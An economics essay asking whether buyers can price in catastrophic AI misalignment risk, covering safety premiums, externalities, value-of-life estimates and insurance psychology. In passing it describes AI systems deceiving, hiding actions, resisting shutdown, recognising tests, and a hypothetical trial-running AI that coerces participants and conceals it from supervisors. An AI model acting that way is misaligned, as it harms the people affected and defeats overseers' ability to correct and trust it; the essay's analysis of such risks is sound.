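# Can consumer choice price in the risk of catastrophic AI misalignment?

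## What would it mean for buyers to price in catastrophic AI risk?

Economists say that a market prices in a risk when buyers pay more for a safer product by roughly what the reduction in risk is worth. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models sell access to them by monthly subscription or by the amount a customer uses. Some researchers believe that the most capable models carry a chance, perhaps a small one, of causing a catastrophe. If they are right, and if some models are less dangerous than others, customers could in principle pay extra for a safer model and so make caution profitable for the company that built it.

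The danger at issue is misalignment, a model's tendency to act against the intentions of the people who built it or use it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes a harmless laboratory case. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed in place.

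Misalignment is catastrophic when a system pursues unintended aims and causes harm on the scale of mass death or loss of human control. The system would have to be far more capable than the coin collector and have access to important infrastructure, such as power grids or cloud computing. It might give false information, hide its actions or resist shutdown, and regaining control might be impossible or ruinously expensive. If a terrorist gets a weapon recipe from an obedient chatbot, that is a separate problem, which specialists call misuse.

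### How small is the chance?

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a 2023 survey that asked 1,321 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, but the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Customers who ask chatbots the same question will get a narrower range of answers. When Kauk asked 241 language models, the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, probably because those answers reflect published polls.

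*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists several estimates of the probability of a catastrophic outcome from AI: 20% from Yoshua Bengio and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, above 95% from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Buyers who accept either of the last two estimates could not price in the risk as they would a small one, because no discount would make the product worth buying. Bengio and colleagues report that other experts find such outcomes implausible, expecting either that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

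Estimates vary partly because people define catastrophe differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) defines it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democratic institutions. Its panel of 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment within five years at about 17% if companies and governments carry on as they are, and at 9% if they take practical, cost-effective precautions. Forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition (800 million deaths, in one case) gave estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

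So "low-probability" is an assumption, and many informed people reject it. It is easiest to defend for one product over one year. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.05% a year, and any single model would account for only part of that. But the panel's 17% over five years is more than 3% a year, which few people would call small if it were an aeroplane's chance of crashing.

### Two models that differ only in price and risk

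Suppose two companies sell equally good chatbots. Model A costs $20 a month. Over the coming year it carries a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage. Model B carries a 0.1% chance of the same catastrophe. Ten million people want a chatbot, and for now all of them use A.

The usual way to put a value on such a risk is the expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the damage. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, does this sum for a hypothetical court case: a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is an expected loss of $2 billion. That is model A. Model B's expected loss is $1 billion. Moving all ten million subscribers from A to B therefore saves an expected $1 billion a year, or $100 per subscriber. In general,

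premium per buyer = (risk of A − risk of B) × loss ÷ number of buyers.

The safety premium is the extra price a buyer pays for a safer model of otherwise equal quality. In this market, a premium of $100 a year, or about $8.33 a month, would fully price in the risk. B would then sell for $28.33 a month, while A sold for $20.

Only the difference between the two models enters the formula. If A carried a risk of 5.1% and B one of 5%, the premium would still be $100. But the result moves in direct proportion to that difference and to the size of the loss, and both are things on which experts disagree by factors of ten or a hundred. With ten million subscribers, the justified premium per subscriber per year comes out as follows:

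| Yearly risk of A minus risk of B | Loss of $100 billion | Loss of $1 trillion | Loss of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | $1 | $10 | $100 |
| 0.1 percentage points | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |
| 1 percentage point | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |

A reasonable person could land almost anywhere in this table, which is awkward for anyone trying to set a price.

The premium matters because making a model safer adds expense, slows it down, makes it less capable or leads it to refuse more requests. AI researchers call these drawbacks the alignment tax. Bengio and colleagues note that the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs need extra computing power, and that stronger safeguards can make a system less useful. Say that B's maker spends $300 million a year on the work that halves the risk. If subscribers pay the full $100, the company collects $1 billion and has good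 reason to look for the next improvement, and A's maker has a financial reason to copy B's safety work. If subscribers will pay only a dollar a month more, the company collects $120 million, loses $180 million a year on the work, and would make more money by stopping it.

The outcome therefore depends on willingness to pay, the most that a person or firm would give up to get something. The $100 is the value of the lower risk to everyone the catastrophe would hurt, divided by the number of people who buy chatbots. The lower risk is worth less than $100 to a single buyer, counting only that buyer's own stake.

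Buyers will pay anything close to $100 extra only if they take a probability as small as one in a thousand into account, have a personal reason to pay for reducing it, and can tell which model is safer. Any of these conditions can fail on its own. A subscriber who treats 0.1% as zero will choose A because it is cheaper. One who takes the danger seriously may also choose A, reasoning that a single subscription will not change the risk. And if customers cannot tell the models apart, A's maker can copy B's safety claims onto its own website, save the $300 million and still charge the premium.

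### What customers mean by "safety"

When a company says it wants a safe model, it usually means something more ordinary than avoiding catastrophe. It may mean reliability (the model follows instructions and does not invent facts), privacy (it does not reveal company secrets) or content moderation (it does not produce hate speech under the company's logo). Sellers use the word just as loosely. In a Stanford interview (McDowell, 2026), Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called "AI safety" an overloaded term. Her list of what it covers ran from chemical and biological weapons and cyberwarfare to child safety, users' wellbeing and election integrity.

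Everyday failures differ from a catastrophic one in who bears the losses and who finds out about them. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, a profile in *Fortune*, recounts what happened when Anthropic let a Claude model run the vending machines in its headquarters. The model told staff to pay into an account that did not exist, gave the entire company a 25% discount, and stocked tungsten cubes. The losses were small and fell on the people who had put the model in charge. Anyone who walked past could see them, so customers don't need a theory of risk to avoid a product like that.

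Weil imagines a court case about an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and somebody will sue for the visible damage of $10 million. But a system that would do this might have done something far worse, and Weil supposes that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. No one has to pay for the expected loss from that possibility, which is $2 billion, or two hundred times the visible damage.

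Kahn points out that much of what Anthropic studies for safety, such as how to make models stick to human intentions, is also what businesses want. A customer who pays for a model that follows instructions may therefore be funding useful safety research without meaning to. But a model's good behaviour in ordinary work is weak evidence of how it would behave in the worst case, because a misaligned system might hide its aims, and current models can often recognise when someone is testing them.

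### Does safety sell?

The best-known proponents of the optimistic view are at Anthropic. Most of the company's revenue comes from businesses, and Daniela Amodei argued in the interview McDowell published that businesses are risk-averse and do not want unsafe models: "It's actually really good for business to be safe." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the same case to Kahn, citing "synergies" between safety work and models that appeal to companies.

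The argument is plausible, but the failures that Daniela Amodei said customers dislike were everyday ones, namely hallucinations (invented facts) and harmful outputs. In the same interview, she conceded that a tension has appeared over time as models grow more capable. Anthropic had held back a new class of model to deal with its cybersecurity risks while customers were asking for it, so the caution came from the seller rather than the buyers.

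Competition could also erode a safety premium. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, expresses sympathy for cynics who read Anthropic's warnings as marketing, and takes seriously the possibility that rival models become interchangeable and free ones become "good enough". Sellers of interchangeable goods compete on price, so a safety premium could survive in such a market only if buyers saw safety as a real difference between products.

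Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, takes the sceptical view because he sees the risk as an externality, a cost or benefit of a purchase that falls on people other than the buyer and seller. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, he gives the example of someone buying and using an OpenAI product that may harm a third person who had no part in the deal. The price doesn't include that risk. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) grants that markets give users some protection, since they can switch to a competitor or demand compensation when a product harms them. A third person who isn't a customer can't put pressure on the company by switching.

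Catastrophic misalignment falls on both sides of Weil's line, because a large enough disaster would harm buyers as well as other people. The experts Saeri and colleagues consulted rated AI users and the affected public as the groups most vulnerable to nearly all of the study's 24 risks. Buyers therefore bear some of the risk, but only a small share. If a disaster threatened all eight billion people equally, the ten million subscribers in the example would be one in 800 of those at risk.

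Bengio and colleagues treat the problem as a market failure. Private companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many possible harms from AI fall on third parties. For example, when people use AI to make intimate images of someone without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that the developer does not. Competition makes the problem worse, because a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Saeri and colleagues similarly argue that the firm that slows down bears the cost while society gets the benefit. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues built a model of this race, and UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes its central trade-off, which is that a firm cannot spend on safety what it spends on moving faster.

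Lawsuits might force the missing cost back into the price, since a company that expects to pay for harm will charge for the risk or reduce it. Bengio and colleagues doubt that existing law can achieve this. Victims may struggle to trace an injury to a particular design choice, and responsibility is divided among the developer, the firms that build on the model, and the user. Developers also know things about their models that outsiders do not, including what went wrong in training and in internal tests. Weil adds that the threat of ordinary compensation cannot deter the largest disasters, because the damages would bankrupt the company or the courts would no longer be working. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly argues from economic theory that the risk that builds up when firms deploy AI systems without checking the systems' work has no price, and that private incentives favour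 speed over checking.

Some customers may still care about strangers and gladly pay to protect them. It is hard to learn by asking whether there are enough of them to matter, because what people say they would choose (stated preference) can differ from what they choose when they have to pay (revealed preference). *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay on markets and AI risk, uses the example of a noisy bakery. The customers may all prefer a town with quiet bakeries, but a bakery that spends nothing on soundproofing can sell cheaper bread. People buy the cheaper loaf because one loaf makes no audible difference to the neighbours.

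## How much would a fully informed buyer pay for a safer model?

A buyer who knows the true probabilities and can tell which model is safer must still decide whose safety to pay for. Even if a government and a subscriber agree exactly about the danger, the government will be willing to pay an enormous amount and the subscriber an amount too small to bill, because the government adds up the benefit to every citizen while the subscriber counts only the benefit to one person.

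### What safety is worth to everyone together

Governments already price small risks of death using the value of a statistical life, the total that a group of people would pay for small risk reductions expected to save one life among them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, they would pay $10 million in total to save one life on average. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, explains that researchers estimate this value from stated preferences in surveys or from revealed preferences, such as what people pay for bike helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work.

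The economist Charles Jones applied this method to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than the roughly $85,000 that the American economy produces per person in a year, but it is a single price for protecting perhaps 40 years of remaining life, which makes it more reasonable than it may seem. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, people could pay in instalments of 5–10% of income a year. Jones cites the Covid-19 pandemic as a precedent, when Americans facing a mortality risk of about 0.3% gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost activity.

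The calculation extrapolates its main input from much smaller risks. Studies usually value risk reductions of around 1 in 10,000, and a 1% risk is a hundred times larger. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid the smaller risk may not have $100,000 to avoid the larger one. The paper's full model accounts for this, because giving up another dollar reduces welfare more when consumption is lower.

In that model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a risk of extinction that strikes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The best division satisfies

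s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life,

where s is the share of income that goes to safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years, counted in years of present consumption, and comes to about 180. With deliberately low guesses for the other two terms, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so a society should spend nearly 2% of its income on the problem.

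Jones then replaced the guesses with an explicit curve linking spending to risk. The baseline case has a 1% risk, of which money can remove at most half, and an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which brings the risk down to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a good deal:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
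|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Changing several assumptions at once gives a wider range. In ten million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, the best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of runs. But in a third of the runs the best spending was nothing at all. Those runs mostly combined a low risk with spending that did little to reduce it. The model's rule of thumb is to spend nothing if

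share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove × years available × willingness to pay < 1,

where willingness to pay means what people would give to be rid of the whole removable risk, in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above the threshold. With an initial risk of 0.1% instead of 1%, the product falls to 0.3, and spending stops.

The case for paying depends heavily on how much safety a dollar buys, which nobody has measured. In the baseline, spending a year of American GDP (about $28 trillion) removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk, at a cost of $112 trillion per point. Shulman and Thornley judge that a ten-year programme costing under $400 billion would cut the chance of a global catastrophe from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI by at least 0.1 percentage points, which is less than $4 trillion per point. In the invented example of models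 A and B, B's maker paid $300 million a year for a cut of 0.1 points, and at prices like that even a very small risk is worth reducing.

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, so an American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in it. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 of 330 million American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the official range, and discount the total by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves a benefit of $646 billion. The programme is worth its cost even if Americans care nothing for foreigners or future generations.

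Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much higher figures. They imagine a benevolent planner deciding for humanity about AI that can do all valuable work better than people. To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year forever. To remove a 1% immediate risk and a further 1% risk fifty years later, the planner would still give up at least 10% of consumption a year, and about 25% if AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 3%.

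These prices differ from Jones's partly because Growiec and Prettner ask what complete safety would be worth, while Jones asks how much to spend on measures that only partly work. The planner also expects to be very rich. Someone who gives up 87.5% of their consumption, when it grows by 30% a year, is back at today's standard of living in seven or eight years, so the figure is a poor guide to what people would pay out of their current incomes.

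It also depends on how much extra wealth adds to wellbeing. If the benefit of wealth levels off at the rate Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the planner would build such an AI only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. If wealth keeps adding to wellbeing without limit, as they assume for the prices above, the planner would accept a 45% chance. This is one reason they advise caution about their results. Both papers still support the view that a society acting together should pay a lot for a modest reduction in risk, provided it can buy something that works.

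### What one subscriber would pay

Societies seldom act together, even when the parties are governments. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts catastrophic risk by 0.1 percentage points. The United States should not buy it alone, because it is worth only $646 billion to the country, but if a coalition of countries split the cost, they would all gain.

A chatbot subscriber is in the same position on a much smaller scale. The typical person in Jones's model is selfish, but when that person spends more, everyone else does too, so the risk responds to total spending. Without that link, one American's spending has one 330-millionth of the effect. The product that had to exceed 1 drops from 3 to about 0.00000001, so a selfish individual should spend nothing.

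A simple calculation gives the same result, using illustrative numbers because no one knows the true ones. It assumes that a billion people use AI models, and that if they all switched to a safer one, the chance of a catastrophe that kills everybody would fall by one percentage point. If every switch contributes equally, one user's switch cuts the chance by 1 in 100 billion. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth a hundredth of a cent to the user.

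If all billion users switched, each would get the full one-point reduction in risk, worth $100,000 by Jones's arithmetic. A selfish buyer should therefore vote for a law that makes everyone pay $1,000 for the safer model, even though the same buyer, with the same beliefs, should not pay even one cent for it when choosing individually.

Economists call this kind of safety a public good because people who don't pay for it still benefit, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. It depends partly on knowledge, which spreads easily. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a paper on who should pay for the computing power that safety research needs, treats safety knowledge as a stock that lowers the danger as it grows. If B's maker publishes what it learns and A's maker uses it, A's customers get some of the benefit without paying B's price.

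Few people are entirely selfish, however, and even a little concern for strangers makes the switch worth much more. One user's switch saves 0.08 lives on average (eight billion lives times 1 in 100 billion). To a user who values each of those lives at one-millionth of their own, the switch is worth about $0.80, which is 8,000 times the selfish figure. That is a small weight, equivalent to paying $10 to save a stranger's life. By the same reasoning, a donor who would give $5,000 to save a life should be willing to pay $400 for the safer model.

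In general, the most that a consistent buyer would pay is

A fully informed buyer would pay up to this much extra for a safer model: (cut in risk if all users switch ÷ number of users) × value of own life × (1 + weight on each stranger × 8 billion). The first term is the cut in risk from one buyer switching, assuming each user contributes equally. The last term adds the value the buyer places on the lives of the world's other 8 billion people, where the weight is the value of a stranger's life as a fraction of the buyer's own.

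| Cut in risk if all switch | Number of users | Own life only | Strangers count one-millionth | Strangers count one ten-thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1 billion | $0.00001 | $0.08 | $8 |
| 1 point | 1 billion | $0.0001 | $0.80 | $80 |
| 0.1 points | 10 million | $0.001 | $8 | $800 |
| 1 point | 10 million | $0.01 | $80 | $8,000 |

Each figure is the total for the whole period of reduced risk, so over ten years, $8 is less than seven cents a month. The amounts in the selfish column stay small under any plausible assumption. Those in the altruistic columns range from very little to more than most people could spend, and they depend as much on how much weight the buyer gives to strangers as on the size of the danger.

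The assumption that every switch contributes equally may also be wrong. A developer probably won't change its plans over one lost subscription, and may react only each time it loses another million customers. Each customer would then have about a one-in-a-million chance of tipping the decision, but the effect of tipping it would be a million times larger, so the average effect of a switch would be the same. But a customer who knows that the total is far from the next million can be sure that switching will achieve nothing. The riskier developer might also cut its price and attract someone else to replace the customer who left.

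### What a very large customer would pay

A customer with a noticeable share of the market has more reason to pay for a safer model. For example, a firm worth $1 trillion that makes up 1% of demand for AI models would cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, by switching alone. If the catastrophe would wipe out the firm, that reduction is worth up to $100 million to its owners, even if they have no concern for others.

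For comparison, 1% of a billion subscriptions at $20 a month costs $2.4 billion a year. If the percentage point of risk refers to one year, the firm could justify paying about 4% more for the safer model, or 83 cents per subscription per month. A hundred such firms would together pay an extra $10 billion a year, while a billion selfish individuals with the same number of subscriptions would pay an extra $100,000.

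The premium a buyer can justify falls quickly as the buyer gets smaller, because a smaller firm has both less to lose and less influence. A company worth $1 trillion that makes up 1% of demand could justify paying $100 million extra, while one worth $10 billion that makes up 0.01% of demand could justify only $10,000. Only a handful of customers, such as the biggest technology companies and national governments, come close to the first case.

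Even for them, $100 million is an upper limit. Limited liability means shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. If lenders have a claim on $600 billion of the firm's value, shareholders stand to lose $400 billion and should approve a premium of only $40 million. They also have no financial reason to count harm to anyone outside the firm, unless liability law or an insurer gives them one.

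Managers have even weaker reasons to pay. The $100 million comes out of this year's profit, on which a manager's bonus may depend. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000, the purchase makes no observable difference, and the board cannot distinguish it from waste. A manager who expects to leave in three years would gain little from a reduction in risk that arrives in ten. And since rivals get the same reduction for free, the firm that pays puts itself at a disadvantage.

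### When other people's choices undo one's own

Protection may also be worth less to a buyer when other people have none. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) analyzes this problem for airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags is still exposed to bombs in bags transferred from other airlines, which it has no time to check.

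Their example has two identical airlines. Without screening, an airline has a 20% chance of loading a bomb that destroys one of its own planes, and a 10% chance of passing one to the other airline. A destroyed plane costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. (The probabilities are wildly high, to keep the arithmetic easy.) One airline's expected costs are as follows:

| | Other airline screens | Other airline does not screen |
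|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 185 | 285 |
| This airline does not screen | 200 | 280 |

If the other airline screens, screening is worth buying, because it costs 185 and removes an expected loss of 200. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is a 10% chance that a transferred bag will destroy the plane anyway and the money spent on screening will be wasted. That lowers the benefit of screening to 180, which is less than its cost. So either both airlines screen or neither does. Each outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither airline gains by changing its choice alone. But both are better off when they both screen, since each then pays 185 instead of facing an expected loss of 280.

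The problem is worse on computer networks because a virus that enters through one unprotected machine can infect all the others, whereas a bomb explodes only once. With the same probabilities and 50 unprotected machines on the network, protection that would be worth 200 to an isolated owner is worth about 1. Kunreuther and Heal show that the incentive to protect one's own machine falls to zero as the number of unprotected machines grows.

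A misaligned AI system that spreads or seizes infrastructure would resemble the virus more than the bomb. But the effect Kunreuther and Heal describe is strong only when the danger from others is large. If everyone else's AI systems together carry a 1% risk of catastrophe, a buyer's own precaution keeps 99% of its value. A buyer who puts that risk at 95%, about Yudkowsky's estimate, should pay a twentieth of what the same precaution would be worth if other systems posed no danger.

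For small risks, ordinary subscribers have almost nothing to gain from buying a safer model. An airline that screens baggage removes a danger of its own, but nearly all of a chatbot user's risk comes from the systems that other people use. Kunreuther and Heal note that when protection costs more than the loss it prevents for its buyer, the only equilibrium is for nobody to buy it, even if everyone would be better off buying together. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and persuading one user to buy first does not make buying worthwhile for the next.

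Large customers might be able to lead others to buy the safer model. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) sets out conditions under which a change by some parties leads the rest to follow. But if the risk from elsewhere is 1%, the firm that would pay $100 million if everyone else were safe would still pay $99 million if no one else were. Other firms' choices could therefore change its decision only if the price were between those two figures. Falling prices are more likely to spread adoption, because the $300 million that B's maker spends on safety costs $30 per subscriber with ten million subscribers and $3 with a hundred million.

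### Do people pay for other people's safety?

One objection is that people don't shop by expected value. Some choose on principle, as people who joined the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT did, or because they like being the sort of person who buys the responsible product. To such buyers, it does not matter that one purchase has no measurable effect.

Road safety surveys can test whether people would pay for the safety of others, by asking what they would pay for a device that protects only them and for a public measure that protects everybody. Andersson, Levivier and Lindberg, in *Privated and public willingness to pay for safety*, argue that people should pay at least as much for the public measure, because it protects others as well as themselves. Svensson and Vredin (2007), in *Willingness to Pay for Private and Public Safety*, report that earlier studies almost always found people would pay less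 for the public measure, and trace part of the gap to respondents' ages and attitudes. *Benevolence and the value of road safety* (2009) lists exceptions and calls the evidence on altruism inconclusive.

Some of the gap arises because the studies compared different products. Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues (2024), in *The value of safety or the value of the good?*, asked 2,667 Swedes about matched private and public safety measures for pedestrians and cyclists. To halve the risk of an accident, people said they would pay about 18 kronor a month for their own studded tyres or shoes and 12 for better anti-slip treatment of public paths. Results for lights were similar. For a phone app that warns drivers, people would pay more for a public version (about 11 kronor) than a private one (about 8), perhaps because they trusted the public version more. *Willingness to pay for private and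 public traffic safety improvements* found no significant difference when the private and public goods were identical.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that ethics will fill the gap, because public safety is easier to support in the surveys than in a chatbot market. In the surveys, everyone pays for the public measure through a tax, so nobody can free-ride. Compulsion may put some people off, however. Gyrd-Hansen, Kjær and Nielsen (2016), in *The value of mortality risk reductions*, found that respondents offered less when the tax was uniform and compulsory.

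But the surveys can't rule out weak altruism that would still matter for AI. The Swedish questionnaire described a city of 10,000 people. If a respondent counts each neighbour's safety as one-millionth as important as their own, 10,000 neighbours raise the value of a public measure by 1%, which no survey would detect. With eight billion people at risk, the same weight multiplies the value by about 8,000. A weight of one ten-thousandth would double what people in such a city offer for public measures, and the studies show no sign of that. The results are therefore compatible with the middle column of altruistic buyers, who would pay between eight cents and $80, but hard to reconcile with the last column.

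Real people might not value protecting eight billion strangers at eight billion times what they would pay to protect one. Andersson Järnberg and colleagues offered half of their respondents a 50% cut in accident risk and the other half a 10% cut, and the two groups were willing to pay about the same. One explanation they suggest is that people were valuing the lights and the studded tyres themselves rather than the reduction in risk. If customers bought a "safe" chatbot for the same reason, its maker would earn some extra income, but no more for halving the risk of catastrophe than for cutting it by a tenth.

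## How do people treat small chances of disaster?

A buyer who thinks in expected values pays ten times as much to remove a danger that is ten times as likely. The Swedes in the road-safety survey did not, but they may have been valuing the products rather than the safety. Insurance is a cleaner test because it protects only the person who buys it, and an experimenter can fix the price, the size of the loss and its probability. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have used it to study how people respond to a small chance of a large loss.

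### Likely small losses and unlikely large ones

Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977), in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, asked people to imagine urns that each held 1,000 balls, most of them red and the rest blue. A player who drew a blue ball lost points, unless they had bought insurance for one point. Urns with fewer blue balls had larger losses, so the expected loss was always one point. For example, one urn had a single blue ball and a loss of 1,000 points, and another had 250 blue balls and a loss of four points.

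Because insurance costs exactly the expected loss, a player who cares only about the average has no reason to insure one urn rather than another, but a player who dislikes risk should insure against the 1,000-point loss first. Slovic's players instead insured against the likely small losses and left the rare large one uncovered.

*Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1977) describes a more realistic version, in which people spent five hours playing a computer game about running a farm. They chose crops, fertilisers and insurance for each year, and the farm's results determined their pay. They too preferred to insure against likely, small losses.

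Slovic and colleagues offered two explanations. Losing 1,000 points may hurt less than 1,000 times as much as losing one point, which would make insurance against the rarest loss look like the worst deal. Or people may refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability is below some threshold.

The players' own comments fit the threshold explanation. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, report that people in the experiments, and homeowners in a related survey, did not want to worry about unlikely hazards. The psychologists found this understandable, because people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and anyone who worried about every remote danger would get little else done. Many people also saw insurance as an investment, so a policy that never paid out felt like wasted money. By that standard a safer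 chatbot is a bad investment, because the buyer sees no return even when it works.

The urn result has not held up well, however. Theil, in *To Insure or not to Insure*, gave 118 students in Vienna the same six problems but stated the losses in money instead of points, and the odds as losses per thousand instead of balls in an urn. The students now insured most often against the rarest loss:

| Chance of loss | Loss in Slovic's urns (points) | Share who insured in Theil's version |
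|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 59.8% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 200 | 59.0% |
| 10 in 1,000 | 100 | 57.3% |
| 50 in 1,000 | 20 | 41.9% |
| 100 in 1,000 | 10 | 36.8% |
| 250 in 1,000 | 4 | 28.2% |

The pattern was much the same when Theil set the premium above or below the expected loss. Theil pooled these answers with those from earlier experiments, 491 people in all, and concluded that the original preference was an artefact of how Slovic and colleagues had presented the problem.

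Theil's students had no money at stake, but the subjects in an experiment by Laury, McInnes and Swarthout (2009) did. They first took a general-knowledge quiz, for which all but one earned $60. They then made 18 decisions about whether to insure against drawing an orange ball from a basket. One decision, chosen at random, counted, and it could cost them some or all of their earnings. When the expected loss and the insurer's markup stayed the same, subjects bought more insurance against the less likely losses. The economists concluded that if people underinsure against catastrophes in ordinary life, low probability alone does not explain it.

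So people do sometimes take rare disasters into account, but the word "insurance" may itself make them more careful. *Exaggerated Risk* cites several studies in which people avoided risk more when the same gamble was worded as insurance. Someone comparing chatbots sees two products with different features, and nobody describes the extra cost of the safer one as insurance against disaster.

### When ignoring a danger is reasonable

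People may also ignore a rare danger because finding out about it takes too much time. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that people weigh costs and benefits much as economists assume, but don't find it worth the time to learn an event's true probability when that probability is below a certain level.

An earlier draft, *Ignoring Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2001), sets out the model. A consumer knows how much a disaster would cost and knows that insurance exists, but does not know the probability of the disaster or the price of a policy. Insurers know the probability, and for each dollar of cover they charge

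price = probability × (1 + markup).

The consumer can ignore insurance, buy from the first insurer at whatever price it charges, or spend time and effort learning the probability and comparing prices. To judge whether searching is worthwhile, the consumer imagines every combination of probability and price that it might reveal and works out how much cover to buy in each case. The consumer then averages the outcomes, giving more weight to the more likely combinations, and subtracts the time and effort of searching. The consumer should search only if the result is better than both ignoring insurance and buying at once.

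For a worked example, take a homeowner with total wealth of $200,000 who could lose half of it in a flood. Assume that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to the homeowner's wellbeing, a common way to represent dislike of risk. The most that this person would pay for full cover is then

$200,000 × (1 − 2^(−probability)).

If insurers add a markup of 20%, the figures are as follows:

| Chance of a flood this year | Price of full cover | Most the homeowner would pay | Gain from buying |
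|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1,200 | $1,382 | $182 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $120 | $138.58 | $18.58 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $12 | $13.86 | $1.86 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1.20 | $1.39 | $0.19 |

Every policy in the table is worth its price. But if finding that out takes an hour, and the homeowner values an hour at $20, the search is worthwhile only when the chance of a flood is above about 1 in 930. Below that, it is rational for the homeowner to ignore flood insurance altogether.

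The homeowner could also buy insurance without doing the search. Kunreuther and Pauly point out that a premium carries information about the risk, so someone who trusts competition to keep insurers efficient can buy at the market price with some confidence. They concede that people often don't, and suggest that many expect insurers to overcharge.

The time it takes to learn which model is safer is enough to explain a selfish chatbot subscriber's indifference. If switching to a safer model is worth a hundredth of a cent to the subscriber, and an hour of their time is worth $20, the question is worth about a fiftieth of a second of their time. For an altruist who values the switch at $8, it is worth 24 minutes. Only a customer with something like $100 million at stake can afford to hire people to investigate.

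It can be sensible for each person to ignore a small risk but a mistake for a country to do so. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) gives the example of a risk of 1 in 500,000, which one person may do best to ignore. If 200 million people face it, about 400 of them will be harmed, so a regulator should pay attention.

People often ignore the odds even when someone gives them the figures, so the effort of learning them can't be the whole explanation. Kunreuther and Pauly cite an experiment on risky business decisions in which only 22% of subjects asked for the probabilities. When the experimenters gave another group precise probabilities, fewer than 20% mentioned them while explaining their choices. People who buy warranties for stereos and computers rarely cite the chance of a breakdown as a reason.

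### Some people pay nothing and others pay far too much

In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (1993), McClelland, Schulze and Coursey let subjects bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss. The probability of the loss ranged from 0.9 to 0.01. For most of that range, the average bid was close to the expected loss. At 0.01, where the expected loss was four cents, subjects split into those who bid nothing and those who bid much more than four cents.

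Four cents may be too little to think about, so a second experiment raised the loss to $40 and the expected loss to 40 cents. The bids split again and stayed split over 50 rounds.

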